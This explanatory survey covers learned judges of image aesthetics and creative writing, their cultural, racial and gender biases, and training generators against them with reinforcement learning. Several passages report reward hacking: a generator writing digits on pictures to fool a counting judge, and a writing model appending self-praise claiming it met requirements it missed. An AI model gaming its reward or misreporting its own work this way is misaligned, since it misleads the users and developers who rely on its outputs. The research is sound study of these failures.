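| Museum: European Paintings | 2,289 | 35 |
| Museum: Asian Art | 30,597 | 60 |
| Museum: Africa, the Ancient Americas and Oceania | 6,191 | 0 |
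| Museum: Islamic Art | 13,054 | 0 |
| Museum: European Sculpture and Decorative Arts | 37,709 | 1 |
| Museum: Arms and Armor | 7,260 | 0 |
| WikiArt: cityscapes | 4,602 | 539 |
| WikiArt: portraits | 14,112 | 693 |
| WikiArt: landscapes | 13,358 | 505 |
| WikiArt: Cubism | 2,235 | 12 |
| WikiArt: abstract paintings | 4,968 | 0 |
| WikiArt: Edouard Cortès | 214 | 208 |
| WikiArt: Pablo Picasso | 762 | 1 |
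| WikiArt: Salvador Dalí | 479 | 0 |

Only 177 museum images scored 6.5 or higher. They included 72 oil paintings and 60 Japanese woodblock prints. Two printmakers, Hokusai and Hiroshige, made 55 of the images. Taylor and colleagues conclude that the predictor favors art by Western and Japanese artists. But the museum results alone can't separate the effect of culture from that of medium. Photographs of three-dimensional objects, including European sculpture, scored poorly whatever the objects' origin, and the departments with no high scores hold many such objects. The researchers acknowledge that a bias towards flat, figurative art may explain part of the pattern.

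WikiArt contains only pictures, so it gives clearer evidence of a taste for realism. No abstract painting scored 6 or higher. Cortès and Antoine Blanchard, who both painted French street scenes, had 376 images above 6.5 between them, and these may account for most of the high-scoring cityscapes. Training a generator on the 6.5 subset would therefore expose it to many pictures in the style of Cortès and hardly any Cubism, even if its developers made no decision about style.

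### Who supplied the ratings

Schuhmann trained the predictor on three sets of ratings. The largest, AVA, has 255,530 photographs from DPChallenge, an English-language website for photography contests, with an average of 210 ratings each. Simulacra Aesthetic Captions has 146,372 AI-generated images rated by 294 AI enthusiasts, and the 50 most active supplied 87.4% of the ratings. According to its documentation, the participants were largely Western and their taste leaned towards science, fantasy and "nerdy" subjects. LAION-Logos has 26,730 images, mostly of logos and other designs with text, rated by 18 volunteers. In both smaller sets, a typical image had a single rating.

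The three sets also measure different things. The volunteers rated how much they liked an image in itself, but contest voters judged how well a photograph handled a theme, such as skyscapes. The AVA paper found that photographs in contests about negative themes, such as fear, tended to get lower scores, and that the photographs voters disagreed about most were often unconventional. The predictor learned only from each photograph's average rating, so it had no information about that disagreement and treats a low score in a contest about fear as a sign of low quality.

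Schuhmann said in his video that he chose the network by looking at its results and weighted the datasets according to his own taste. Taylor and colleagues say that the predictor was designed to the taste of one Western man. That fairly describes the final choices, but the photographs' scores are based on more than 50 million contest votes, and CLIP adds associations it learned from the web. Nobody has retrained the predictor with different raters, so its biases can plausibly be traced to these sources, but how much each contributed is unknown. Schuhmann invited others to improve the predictor, but LAION had not released a replacement by January 2026.

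### Asking for blur, gloom or ugliness

Guo, Qian and colleagues (2026), in *Position*, tested what happens when a user asks for something most people would find unattractive. They had a language model rewrite 300 ordinary captions so that each requested two to four effects such as poor lighting, clashing colors or a gloomy mood. Ten generators each made one image from the ordinary caption and one from the rewritten prompt. A large model, which agreed closely with human raters in a check, decided which image fitted the rewritten prompt better. The researchers then gave the judges the same pairs and prompts.

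In one pair, the prompt specified a noisy, badly lit picture with little background detail. HPSv3 gave 0.17 to the image that followed these instructions and 11.56 to the polished image that ignored them. Across all the pairs with a clear answer, HPSv3 scored the correct image higher 38.1% of the time, below the 50% expected by chance.

In a separate test to isolate emotion, the researchers generated happy faces and edited them to look angry, afraid or sad while trying to keep everything else the same. They then measured how often each judge picked the image that matched a prompt for the negative emotion. The table gives the percentage of correct choices in both tests and includes BLIP, which was not trained on votes about quality, for comparison.

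| Judge | Unattractive effects | Anger | Fear | Sadness |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BLIP | 96.5 | 96 | 79 | 95 |
| PickScore | 85.1 | – | – | – |
| ImageReward | 76.2 | 55 | 49 | 77 |
| HPSv2 | 56.5 | 70 | 64 | 88 |
| HPSv3 | 38.1 | 19 | 32 | 44 |

BLIP's results show that the prompts were not too complicated for this kind of model. ImageReward is built on BLIP but did worse than it in every column, so training on human preferences had made the judge less sensitive to these requests. HPSv3, which predicted ordinary votes best in Ma and colleagues' comparison, did worst here.

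Guo and colleagues also compared generators tuned for aesthetics with their base models. They generated images from the rewritten prompts but used HPSv3 to score them against the ordinary captions, so a high score meant the generator had produced a conventionally attractive picture despite the request. DanceFlux, trained against a version of HPSv2 and a CLIP score, averaged 12.8, and its base model, Flux Dev, averaged 9.1. Playground 2.5 averaged 7.1 and its base model 4.4. A version of Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium trained against PickScore averaged 10.7 and the original 6.5.

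For about 64% of the rewritten prompts, the image DanceFlux made from the prompt fitted it no better than the image it made from the ordinary caption. Playground also followed the rewritten prompts significantly less often than its base model did. The PickScore version showed no significant drop from its base model, even though its images looked more polished, so tuning for aesthetics does not always make a generator disregard such prompts. Flux Krea, which its developers tuned to their own taste instead of an average one, followed the prompts best in the Flux family.

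The generators showed the same pattern with emotions. On a BLIP-based measure of how well faces matched the requested expression, DanceFlux scored 0.61 for happy faces but only 0.27 for angry ones, while Flux Dev scored about 0.5 for both. DanceFlux often produced a neutral or cheerful face when the prompt asked for a negative emotion.

### Famous paintings with low scores

*Universal Aesthetic Alignment Artistic Expression* (Guo, Qian and colleagues, 2026) reports that HPSv3 gave Edvard Munch's *The Scream* a score of 5.23, although attractive AI-generated images typically get 10 to 15. The paper's poster adds a score of 1.73 for Henri Matisse's *Luxe, Calme et Volupté*. About 10,000 paintings from a research collection averaged 5.86, below the averages of nine of the 11 generators that Ma and colleagues had scored. BLIP matched the paintings to their captions almost perfectly, so their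 content was not hard for such a model to recognize.

These comparisons are not the best evidence, because HPSv3 learned from pairs of images made for the same prompt. *The Scream* might get a low score just because images for its caption tend to score low.

Guo and colleagues' test with real photographs avoids this problem. They found 2,928 photographs in AVA that deliberately used effects such as blur, grain or extreme exposure. A language model wrote two captions for each photograph, one that mentioned the effect and one that described only the content. A generator made a clean image from the content-only caption, and HPSv3 scored both pictures against the caption that mentioned the effect. The clean images scored 5.90 points higher on average. Under the plain Bradley–Terry formula, that gap implies that 99.7% of people would prefer the clean image, even though it lacks the effect the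 prompt requested.

### Average taste as a default

Defenders of an average taste argue that every generator needs a default. Someone who types "a cat on a sofa" hasn't specified the lighting or sharpness, so a developer who supplies what most people like will usually satisfy them. Defenders add that many of the effects in Guo and colleagues' prompts are technical flaws, which users normally want a generator to avoid. Guo and colleagues accept that a system may follow general preferences when the user hasn't asked for anything else. But they reply that clarity is the only quality they tested that could be considered technical, and that photographers blur pictures deliberately to convey movement or mood.

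Their main objection is that the preference persists after the user has asked for something else, at which point it is no longer a default. The experiments support this objection. They also suggest that developers can keep the default and still have the model follow requests that depart from it. Guo and colleagues report that Google's Nano Banana and OpenAI's GPT-Image can make both conventionally beautiful pictures and deliberately unattractive ones.

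The judges also probably didn't learn an average taste in the first place. Under the guidelines for ImageReward and HPSv2, raters had to put other qualities ahead of following the prompt, and HPSv3's developers discarded the pairs on which raters disagreed. Guo and colleagues add that almost 89% of HPSv3's raters were between 18 and 40. By contrast, PickScore and the original HPS learned from people choosing images for their own prompts. These two judges chose correctly for 85.1% and 83.5% of the pairs with unattractive effects, more than any of the judges trained on hired raters' votes. This gap is consistent with the raters' instructions, but the judges differ in other ways that could also explain it.

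We know less about how many users this affects. A language model wrote the test prompts, and the experiments don't measure how often real users make such requests. Guo and colleagues also predict that people who keep getting polished pictures will come to see them as correct and adjust their own taste, an effect they call "reversed alignment", but they offer no user data to support this.

An alternative is to learn each person's taste separately. *Personalize at Test Time* (2026) fits a separate reward to each of the 631 Pick-a-Pic users with the most comparisons, and holds back 50 pairs per user for testing. A new user has no comparisons to learn from. Even with a perfect record of someone's past choices, a personal judge would have to let the prompt override their usual preference, because a person who usually likes bright, cheerful pictures may ask for a bleak one.

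## What image generators do when trained against these judges

Most generators in these studies are diffusion models, which start from random noise and remove it in steps until a picture appears. Developers train one by adding noise to existing images and having a network learn to predict that noise. The generator then makes pictures like those in its training data, whether or not people find them attractive. To train it on a judge's score as well, researchers had to work out how one number for the finished picture should change what the network does at each step.

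### Denoising as a series of choices

Reinforcement learning requires the probability of each output. A language model can calculate this for any sentence it writes, but the calculation is intractable for a finished picture from a diffusion model. In *Training Diffusion Models with Reinforcement Learning*, Black, Janner and colleagues (2023) avoided the problem by treating every denoising step as a separate action, a method they called denoising diffusion policy optimization (DDPO).

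At each step, the network uses the prompt and the current noisy image to propose a slightly cleaner one. The sampler then adds a small random variation with a known bell-curve distribution, so the probability of that step is easy to calculate. The judge scores only the finished picture, and every step that led to it gets the same credit. The update follows this direction:

average of [ r(x_0, c) × Σ_t ∇ log p(x_{t−1} | x_t, c) ]

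Here c is the prompt, x_t is the image with t steps left, x_0 is the finished image, r is the judge's score, and ∇ is the gradient with respect to the network's weights.

Suppose the network proposes a brightness of 0.50 for one pixel, the random variation makes it 0.60, and the finished picture scores above average for its prompt. The update moves the network's proposal in that situation from 0.50 towards 0.60. A below-average score would have moved it the other way.

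Black and colleagues used DDPO to train Stable Diffusion 1.4 to raise the LAION predictor's score on prompts that named 45 common animals. The generator went from making naturalistic images of the animals to making artistic drawings. The change carried over to animals that weren't in the training prompts and, to a lesser degree, to everyday objects. For the prompt "wolf", the average score rose from 5.95 to 6.63 after the judge scored 20,000 images.

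The researchers knew of no general way to prevent overoptimization, so they picked the last version of each generator before its pictures began to deteriorate. Their sample images therefore show what DDPO produces when a person stops the training in time.

### Following the judge's gradient

DDPO uses only the judge's scores. ReFL, Xu and colleagues' method for training against ImageReward, also passes the judge's gradient back through one randomly chosen late step. At that step, the network predicts the finished picture directly, and the judge scores the prediction. Xu and colleagues report that training was very unstable and gave bad results when they always used the last step. They also trained on LAION images to keep the generator from quickly overfitting to the judge.

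Clark and colleagues called their method DRaFT. When they passed the gradient back through all 50 denoising steps, it tended to explode, and training worked better when they used only the last few steps. Using only the last step made the most efficient use of computing time, and it still changed the whole denoising process because the same network carries out every step. This result is hard to reconcile with Xu and colleagues' experience. Clark and colleagues trained only a small set of added weights and capped the size of each gradient, which may have kept their training stable.

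DRaFT was more than 200 times faster than DDPO with the LAION predictor as the judge, and it also failed sooner. The pictures improved at first, but the generator eventually produced very similar high-scoring images for all the animals.

### Optimizing the starting noise

A diffusion model's picture depends heavily on the noise it starts from. Eyring, Karthik and colleagues (2024), in *ReNO*, left the generator's weights alone and searched for better noise for each prompt. They used generators that other developers had trained to turn noise into a picture in one step, so the gradient had only a short way to travel. ReNO repeats this update:

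ε ← ε + η ∇_ε [ K(ε) + Σ λ_i R_i(G(ε, p), p) ]

The noise is ε, the prompt is p, and G is the frozen generator. Each R_i is a judge with weight λ_i, and η is the step size. K keeps the noise close to the normal length of random noise, which is about 100 for a list of 10,000 random numbers. Without this term, the search could drift to noise unlike any the generator was trained on. ReNO runs 50 updates, which take 20 to 50 seconds in total, and keeps the highest-scoring picture produced.

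Eyring and colleagues tested individual judges and a combination on a generator called SD-Turbo. The table shows how well the generator gave objects the colors the prompt specified, on a scale from 0 to 1, and the LAION predictor's score.

| Judge used | Correct colors | LAION score |
|---|---|---|
| None | 0.551 | 5.65 |
| CLIP | 0.663 | 5.48 |
| ImageReward | 0.772 | 5.61 |
| PickScore | 0.634 | 5.71 |
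| HPSv2 | 0.644 | 5.75 |
| All four | 0.783 | 5.70 |

CLIP and ImageReward made the pictures more faithful but slightly lowered the LAION score, while combining judges improved both measures. Crowdworkers preferred the optimized pictures to SD-Turbo's originals in up to 77% of comparisons. Limited optimization against several judges can therefore produce pictures that people prefer.

### What developers use now

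Developers now rarely use the original versions of these methods, but they still use the ideas behind them. *Advantage Weighted Matching* (2025) describes two later methods, Flow-GRPO and DanceGRPO, as combinations of DDPO's step-by-step formulation with GRPO's comparison of several images for the same prompt. Flow-GRPO raised Stable Diffusion 3.5 Medium's score on a benchmark of objects, counts, colors and positions from 0.63 to 0.95 when the reward checked for those same properties. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* (2026) still trains generators with ReFL, as well as with a faster version of Flow-GRPO.

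A generator trained by any of these methods can go wrong by exploiting flaws that the judge can't detect, exaggerating qualities that the judge scores highly, or losing variety.

### Gains on one score, losses on others

Hong and colleagues trained Janus-Pro, which builds a picture from a sequence of small units, much as a language model builds a sentence. Its failures therefore don't depend on denoising. The researchers used reinforcement learning with four rewards:

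- HPSv2, which they call HPS.
- GDino, an object detector that checks whether the requested objects are present.
- ORM, a language model that accepts images and judges whether a picture matches its prompt.
- HPS and GDino combined.

Training on GDino or ORM raised that reward but lowered the scores for human preference and image quality, which were not part of the reward. Training on HPS raised HPS and the LAION score, but the pictures became less faithful to their prompts. The HPS-trained model's scores began to collapse soon after 1,200 steps. The combined reward gave steadier and more moderate gains.

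These comparisons use the same kinds of judge that the researchers were testing, so results from a separate benchmark, WISE, are useful. In WISE, GPT-4o rates pictures for consistency with the prompt, realism and aesthetic quality. The table gives its ratings, from 0 to 1, for Janus-Pro models with 1 billion and 7 billion parameters.

| Reward | Consistency, 1B | Realism, 1B | Aesthetics, 1B | Consistency, 7B | Realism, 7B | Aesthetics, 7B |
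|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 0.24 | 0.36 | 0.38 | 0.43 | 0.55 | 0.55 |
| HPS | 0.30 | 0.45 | 0.61 | 0.42 | 0.47 | 0.65 |
| GDino | 0.29 | 0.41 | 0.44 | 0.44 | 0.52 | 0.54 |
| ORM | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.51 | 0.44 | 0.58 | 0.60 |
| HPS and GDino | 0.32 | 0.48 | 0.60 | 0.48 | 0.57 | 0.68 |

The smaller model's ratings for attractiveness, realism and faithfulness started so low that every reward improved all three. With HPS as the reward, the larger model's pictures became more attractive but less realistic and slightly less faithful, as expected. The combined reward raised all three ratings for both models but left other problems in place.

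### Flaws the judges can't see

Under all four rewards, Janus-Pro produced malformed objects, including bent tennis rackets, people with extra limbs and a human body with a bear's head. To find out why the judges didn't prevent this, Hong and colleagues collected 202 pairs of pictures, with the same prompt for both pictures in a pair. People had labeled one picture in each pair as free of such flaws and the other as flawed. A judge got one point for scoring the clean picture higher and half a point for a tie.

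HPS chose correctly in 108 pairs and wrongly in 94, an accuracy of 53%, which is too close to 50% to distinguish from guessing with this many pairs. The Aesthetic Score, which is the LAION predictor, scored 42%. Random guessing would land that far from 50%, in either direction, only about one time in 50, so the predictor may slightly favor something that tends to occur with the flaws. ImageReward scored 68%, perhaps because its annotators had rated images for errors. GDino gave both pictures the same score in 143 pairs. For a prompt asking for a handbag to the left of a toaster, both HPS and ORM gave the flawed picture the higher score.

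Training is unlikely to fix an extra arm if the judge can't tell that it's wrong. Hong and colleagues describe the malformed objects as exploitation, but much of their evidence also fits a failure to correct existing flaws. They trained a separate judge to detect these flaws, and its scores did not meaningfully improve during training with any of the rewards. This shows that training left the flaws in place, but not that the generator learned to add them. The smaller model's realism ratings even rose. The evidence that training made images worse is stronger for the larger model, whose realism fell when it was trained with HPS.

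Black and colleagues found a clearer case of exploitation when they trained a generator to draw a given number of animals. A model called LLaVA described each picture, and the reward measured how closely the description matched the prompt. The generator learned to write something like the number on the picture instead of drawing the right number of animals. One picture had "sixx ttutttas" written above eight turtles. This could earn the reward because LLaVA treated the writing as evidence of the count.

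The method of generating pictures can also let a generator exploit its judge. Flow-GRPO adds randomness during generation, and too much of it leaves visible noise in the pictures. *Advances in GRPO for Generation Models* reports an analysis suggesting that judges may score this noise highly, as if it were fine texture.

### Preferences taken too far

Training against HPS made Janus-Pro's colors so saturated that the pictures looked unrealistic. The problem remained when Hong and colleagues added GDino to the reward. Clark and colleagues had earlier used a different generator and training method, and HPSv2 also made those pictures more colorful and less like photographs. *E-GRPO* (2026) also reports oversaturated pictures when HPS is the only reward. Seeing the same problem across different generators suggests that the judge causes it.

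Oversaturation is a different failure from an extra limb because the judge does respond to color. HPSv2's raters probably preferred vivid pictures to dull ones, but they never saw any as garish as an optimizer can make. Oversaturation is therefore an example of the extremal form of Goodhart's law, and better detection of malformed objects wouldn't fix it.

A judge's preference can also override the prompt. Clark and colleagues trained one generator on a weighted mixture of PickScore, HPSv2 and the LAION predictor, and it sometimes made highly detailed pictures even when the prompt called for a simple style. *Beyond VLM-Based Rewards* shows pictures drifting towards animation late in training, after 780 steps, and others containing people the prompt didn't mention. *E-GRPO* reports human faces or figures in pictures for prompts such as "A jellyfish sleeping in a space station pod", even after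 CLIP was added to the reward. Judges may favor pictures of people because their raters did, but neither paper tests this explanation.

### Changes to the people in pictures

Abdel Magid, Guo and colleagues (2026), in *Bias at the End of the Score*, used ReNO to test how optimizing for one judge at a time changes pictures of people. They used three frozen one-step generators and ran 100 updates, compared with Eyring and colleagues' 50. The results show which changes a judge rewards, but the researchers didn't fine-tune a generator or test a combination of judges.

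For their first test, the researchers asked for full-body photographs of men and women in ordinary situations, such as eating pizza or riding a bike. A classifier sorted each picture into one of four classes, from "neutral" to "high", by how unsuitable it was for a workplace. They counted every class except "neutral", so the measure includes mild cases. Under PickScore, the share of such pictures rose by an average of 19 percentage points for female subjects and 7 for male subjects.

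They also measured how much of the visible person, counting face, hair and clothing, was exposed body skin. Training against PickScore increased this share 2.3 times as much for female subjects as for male ones. Some pictures changed from a clothed person to a nude one, although the prompt asked for neither nudity nor a sexual pose. With ImageReward, whose annotators also rated harmlessness, the classifier's results showed a similar gender gap for one of the three generators.

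The second test used prompts that did not mention race or gender, such as one for a photo of a doctor working in a hospital. The researchers first searched for noise that would produce a person of a particular apparent race and gender from such a prompt. They then optimized that noise against a judge and checked whether the person's apparent race had changed. Their classifier assigned each picture to the group it most resembled, using portraits of people who had reported their own race and gender.

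To measure how often apparent race would change simply because the noise was altered, the researchers used a comparison reward called Incompression, a fixed formula not fitted to human ratings or any other data. It divides a grayscale version of the picture into blocks of 8 by 8 pixels and measures how much fine detail they contain. According to the paper's main text, the reward is higher for pictures with more of this detail, but under the formula in the supplement it is lower. This matters little for the comparison, because the researchers maximized every reward in one set of runs and minimized it in another.

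The table covers the 461 pictures that the classifier first labeled as showing a Black person, and gives the percentage that the classifier labeled as showing a White person afterwards.

| Reward | Maximized | Minimized |
|---|---|---|
| HPS | 86.1 | 23.6 |
| ImageReward | 80.5 | 21.3 |
| CLIP | 32.8 | 8.2 |
| PickScore | 8.0 | 20.6 |
| LAION predictor | 5.7 | 31.2 |
| Incompression | 10.4 | 7.8 |

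Changing the noise can't explain the results under HPS and ImageReward, since Incompression changed the label far less often in either direction. The LAION predictor had the opposite tendency, with more changes to White when the researchers minimized its score. Judges of image quality therefore don't all have the same racial bias, and a developer who switches judges may replace one bias with another.

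Abdel Magid and colleagues then scored existing sets of pictures that differed mainly in the person's apparent race or gender. On average, HPS and ImageReward ranked White people highest and Asian people lowest, even when the prompt contained a negative word such as "dishonest". Both judges' scores therefore differed by race before any optimization. Over 100 updates, the optimizer turned this consistent difference into a change of apparent race in most of the generated pictures.

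The classifier is the weakest part of this evidence. It uses CLIP, and HPS is a fine-tuned CLIP, so the two may share some errors. However, ImageReward is built on a different model and gave similar results. The researchers stress that race is a social category that nobody can read reliably from a face, and that they measured only how a model classified the people in the pictures.

### Losing variety

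Clark and colleagues' generator began to make nearly the same picture for every animal. Each picture could still be attractive, so a judge that scores one picture at a time could not detect the loss of variety. The choice of judge probably made the problem worse. The LAION predictor does not use the prompt, so the generator can maximize its reward by producing one top-scoring picture whether the user asks for a cat or a shark.

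The researchers tried to restore variety by randomly switching off parts of the judge during training, so that the generator couldn't rely on the same features. The pictures still became alike, even when the researchers switched off 95% of the judge. They then added a reward for differences between pictures in the same batch. This produced more variety but lowered the aesthetic score and could make the pictures look overly stylized.

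ReNO increased variety. When Eyring and colleagues generated pictures from 50 starting noises for each prompt, ReNO lowered the average similarity of SD-Turbo's pictures from 0.77 to 0.71, although a slower, 50-step generator in the same family was still more varied, at 0.62. ReNO optimizes each picture separately and for only a few steps, so it can improve many different pictures without changing the generator to favor one. Eyring and colleagues suggest that ReNO also makes the starting points more different by moving the noise away from its average.

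Abdel Magid and colleagues' results show why a general measure of similarity isn't enough. When they used ReNO with HPS, the classifier labeled at least 86% of the pictures from each of the other three racial groups as White, and 99% of those it had already labeled White. The doctors in these pictures could still differ in pose, lighting and background, so a measure of overall similarity might not detect that nearly all of them now looked White.

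## Judges of creative writing

Developers train language models to write stories, poems and greetings much as they train image generators, often with GRPO. A scalar judge scores each text separately, while a comparative judge chooses between two texts. Because the judge is usually a language model, it can also write an argument before giving its verdict.

### Votes from readers

For *LitBench*, Fein, Russo and colleagues (2025) took human judgments from r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where members write short stories from a prompt and vote for the ones they like. Raw vote counts are misleading, partly because a story posted early has more time to collect votes. They therefore paired two stories only if the one with more votes had appeared later. They also required at least 10 votes per story and a clear gap in votes between the two. The longer story still had more votes in about 65% of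 pairs, so they removed pairs until longer and shorter stories won equally often. This left 43,827 pairs for training and 2,480 newer pairs for testing.

The filtering mattered more than the amount of data. A small judge trained on a far larger set without the timing rule leveled off at 65% accuracy on the test pairs. With the timing rule but no correction for length, it reached 70% but usually chose the longer story.

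The best scalar judge trained on the filtered pairs agreed with the votes 78% of the time. Among ten general-purpose models tested without further training, the best, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, agreed 73% of the time, and the weakest less than 60%. *EnGRICH* (2026), which trains judges with the help of human critiques, uses the dataset for both training and testing.

These figures measure agreement with the taste of one forum's users. When Fein and colleagues read 50 of the pairs, they found that winning stories often had an unexpected twist, a clever punchline or wordplay. They note that Reddit's users are disproportionately male, educated and middle-aged, and that people also vote for social reasons.

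The judge did less well on stories written by models. The researchers had GPT-4.1 and GPT-4o write 64 stories for each of 40 prompts, then asked 46 crowdworkers in the US and UK to compare the stories the judge scored highest and lowest. The workers preferred the highest-scored story 57% of the time and the lowest-scored 41%. Claude's choices matched the workers' no better than chance. The best and worst of 64 stories should be easy to tell apart, so either the judge's training on Reddit stories carried over poorly or the 64 stories differed too little. Both explanations matter for training, where the judge scores only model-written text.

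### Written criteria

Developers can give the judge a list of criteria instead of inferring taste from votes. *When Reasoning Supervision Hurts* (2026) describes one such list, the Torrance Test of Creative Writing, which has 14 yes-or-no tests of a text's fluency, flexibility, originality and elaboration.

*WritingBench* (Wu, Mei and colleagues, 2025) uses a language model to write five criteria for each request, each with its own scoring guide. A smaller model, the critic, scores the response from 1 to 10 on each criterion, and the scores are averaged. To test this method, five annotators with a background in linguistics compared pairs of responses to 300 requests. Claude 3.5 Sonnet agreed with them 87% of the time when it used criteria written for the request, 65% with one fixed list, and 59% with lists that experts had written for each subject area. The critic agreed with them 83% of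 the time.

That is higher than any figure for LitBench, but the tasks differ. Only 242 of WritingBench's 1,239 requests concern literature and art, and the rest are for things like financial reports, legal documents and advertisements. Annotators can often see whether a report uses the right figures, which is easier to agree on than whether a story is moving.

### Judges that reason before they choose

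Fein and colleagues found that reasoning step by step made their judges worse, although it helps language models with mathematics. A comparative judge that answered immediately did about as well as the scalar one. When they trained the comparative judge to give reasons first, using explanations written by GPT-4.1, its accuracy fell to 72%.

In *Rewarding Creativity*, Li, Lei and colleagues (2026) got the opposite result with professional screenwriters. The screenwriters compared more than 4,000 pairs of story continuations, each written to fit given characters, earlier events and an outline. The researchers had Gemini 2.5 Pro analyze every pair in both orders, and kept its reasoning only when both verdicts matched the screenwriter's. About 1,400 pairs, roughly a third, passed. They trained the judge on the reasoning for these pairs, then used reinforcement learning on the remaining pairs,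 rewarding each correct verdict. The reinforcement learning also included pairs that several language models had labeled unanimously, so the judge's preferences came partly from other models.

On 500 new pairs, this judge agreed with screenwriters 68.3% of the time. A scalar judge built from the same 32-billion-parameter model agreed 54.1% of the time, Claude Sonnet 4 62.0% and Gemini 60.0%.

The two studies may disagree because Fein and colleagues had about ten times as many human-labeled pairs, which may have been enough for a judge to learn the voters' taste without reasoning. Their reasoning judge also wasn't trained with reinforcement learning, which added 5.2 points in Li and colleagues' experiment. The Reddit voters and the screenwriters judged different stories, so the lower agreement with screenwriters doesn't show that expert taste is harder to predict.

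### Longer texts and self-praise

*Writing-Zero* (Jia, Yang and colleagues, 2025) trained the same base model, Qwen3-32B, against a scalar judge and against a comparative one, mainly on Chinese writing. The scalar judge learned from about 200,000 human preferences. The comparative judge learned from about 10,000 pairs of texts. It writes principles suited to the request, then a critique, then a score for each text.

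To turn comparisons into rewards, the researchers picked one of the policy's own texts at random as a reference, so texts were always compared with the policy's current level. Every text that beat the reference got +1, and the others got −1. The system skipped a request if nearly all the texts won or nearly all lost, because the reference was then probably unusually weak or strong.

| | Scalar judge | Comparative judge |
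|---|---|---|
| Judge's accuracy, creative writing | 64.7% | 57.5% |
| Judge's accuracy, everyday messages | 62.8% | 54.8% |
| Trained model's average response length | 1,872 | 1,292 |
| Part of that spent on self-explanation | 417 | 58 |
| Trained model's WritingBench score | 8.87 | 8.29 |
| Trained model's score on the team's own test | 2.83 | 3.84 |

The model trained against the scalar judge learned to append a passage on how well its text met the user's requirements, even when the text didn't meet them. These passages took up 22% of its output, compared with 4% for the other model. Early in training, some of its responses also turned into gibberish. WritingBench's critic had detailed criteria for every request, but it still scored this model at 8.87, above the 8.55 it gave DeepSeek-R1, then one of the strongest models available.

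The team's own test was more resistant. It used a separate judge trained on human comparisons of responses to the same 211 requests, so the test is still a proxy, but it is closely fitted to the task.

The comparative judge predicted human choices less accurately, yet the model trained against it did better on that test. A developer who chose a judge by its accuracy on existing texts would have picked the wrong one here. But the researchers also changed the optimization method, so the experiment doesn't show which change helped.

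People also judged a second model, Writing-R1, which was trained from a version of the writer already fine-tuned on examples. On 166 requests, they preferred Writing-R1 to its starting point 47 times, preferred the starting point 13 times and saw no difference 106 times. Compared with a model trained from the same start with the scalar judge, Writing-R1 won 28 times, lost 18 and tied 120, a gap that could easily be due to chance.

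### Good writing that ignores the request

A judge of literary quality can also reward a text that doesn't follow the instructions. *RLMR* (Liao, Zhang and colleagues, 2025) gives the example of a request for an advertising slogan of at most 15 words that begins with "X". Its writing judge gives 8.9 to a slogan that follows these rules and 9.0 to one that breaks them, so training would favor the second.

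Their remedy adds a language model that lists the rules in a request and checks whether a text obeys all of them. Simply averaging the two judges' scores can still leave a stylish rule-breaker above the group's average. RLMR instead subtracts a penalty, δ, from every text that breaks a rule, and makes it just large enough to prevent this:

δ ≥ (n · r_max + n · γ − Σ r_i) / (n − k)

Here n is the number of texts in the group, k is the number that break a rule, r_max is the highest score among the rule-breakers, Σ r_i is the sum of all the original scores, and γ is how far below the average a rule-breaker must end up. Suppose three slogans score 8, 7 and 4, only the first breaks a rule, and γ is 1. The penalty is (24 + 3 − 19) / 2 = 4, which lowers the first score to 4 and the average to 5, so GRPO reinforces only the second slogan. If every text breaks a rule, no penalty can separate them,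 and the system discards the group.

The table shows results for Qwen2.5-32B. Claude Sonnet 4 graded the writing from 1 to 10, and ComplexBench and IFEval measure how well a model follows instructions.

| Reward | WritingBench | ComplexBench | IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
| No further training | 6.14 | 74.8% | 83.4% |
| Writing judge only | 7.05 | 68.4% | 80.4% |
| Rule checker only | 5.73 | 83.9% | 82.8% |
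| Average of both | 7.13 | 73.9% | 84.0% |
| RLMR | 7.93 | 79.0% | 86.7% |

With the writing judge alone, responses grew to more than 1,400 tokens (words or parts of words) on average, which makes a word limit hard to keep. The model also followed instructions less well than before training. The size of the model's gain in writing quality is uncertain, because the paper gives 6.35 in its text but 7.05 in its table. RLMR's score also depends partly on discarding groups that offer little to learn from. Without that step, it was 7.34, not far above the score for simple averaging.

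In a human evaluation of 200 tasks, RLMR's responses won 45.5% of comparisons with the model trained only on the writing judge, and 33.5% of those with the model trained on the average. The paper's abstract gives a win rate of 72.75%, which comes from counting every comparison RLMR didn't win as half a win.

### Stories that people preferred

Li and colleagues' storytelling experiment is the strongest evidence that this kind of training can improve fiction. They used their reasoning judge to train a 72-billion-parameter model that had already learned from a large collection of stories. Annotators then compared its stories with those of other models on 300 new prompts. They preferred its stories to those of the model before this training in 72.4% of comparisons, and preferred the earlier model's in 17.5%. Against Gemini 2.5 Pro, which had generated the reasoning used to train the judge, the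 trained model won 59.1% of comparisons and lost 25.4%.

The researchers also trained a version with the same optimization method but with the scalar judge. Annotators preferred the version trained with the reasoning judge in 62.7% of comparisons. Unlike Jia and colleagues' experiment, this comparison isolates the effect of the judge.

Readers' beliefs about who wrote a text can distort such comparisons. *Everyone prefers human writers, including AI* (2025) cites experiments in which people rated identical articles as less meaningful and less competent when they were labeled as machine-written. Evaluators comparing human and machine writing therefore need to hide the source. Models wrote both stories in Li and colleagues' comparisons, so a general dislike of machine writing would not favor either.

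### When the judge also grades the results

Human checks matter most when the same model is used to train a writer and to grade it. Wu and colleagues used WritingBench's critic to select the better half of 24,000 training examples, fine-tuned two small models on them, and scored the results with the same critic. One model rose from 7.43 to 8.49, close to DeepSeek-R1's score. But training on all 24,000 examples gave 8.46, so the critic's selection added only 0.03, even with the same critic doing the scoring.

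In *Igniting Creative Writing in Small Language Models*, Wei, Lu and colleagues (2025) trained a 7-billion-parameter model to write Chinese greetings, using a prompted language model as the judge, and compared the judge's grades with those of people. For common occasions such as the Chinese New Year, the judge rated 96.6% of the trained model's greetings excellent. A second automatic judge rated 92.4% excellent, and human experts 95.0%, up from 57.6% before training.

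The judge had therefore not misled the researchers much. But greetings are short and conventional, and the experts gave 90.0% to a model that had only been fine-tuned on good examples. Judges and readers have more room to disagree about a longer story.

### Ornament mistaken for literature

Some language models give high marks to text that sounds literary but makes no sense. *ChatGPT's taste for literary nonsense sparks alarm* (The Star, 2026) describes tests by Christoph Heilig, a researcher in Munich, on OpenAI's models from GPT-5 to GPT-5.4. He began with three plain sentences about a man walking down a rainy street and seeing a surveillance camera. He then wrote increasingly far-fetched versions, adding bodily references, technical jargon and film noir atmosphere, and asked the models to rate their literary quality out of 10.

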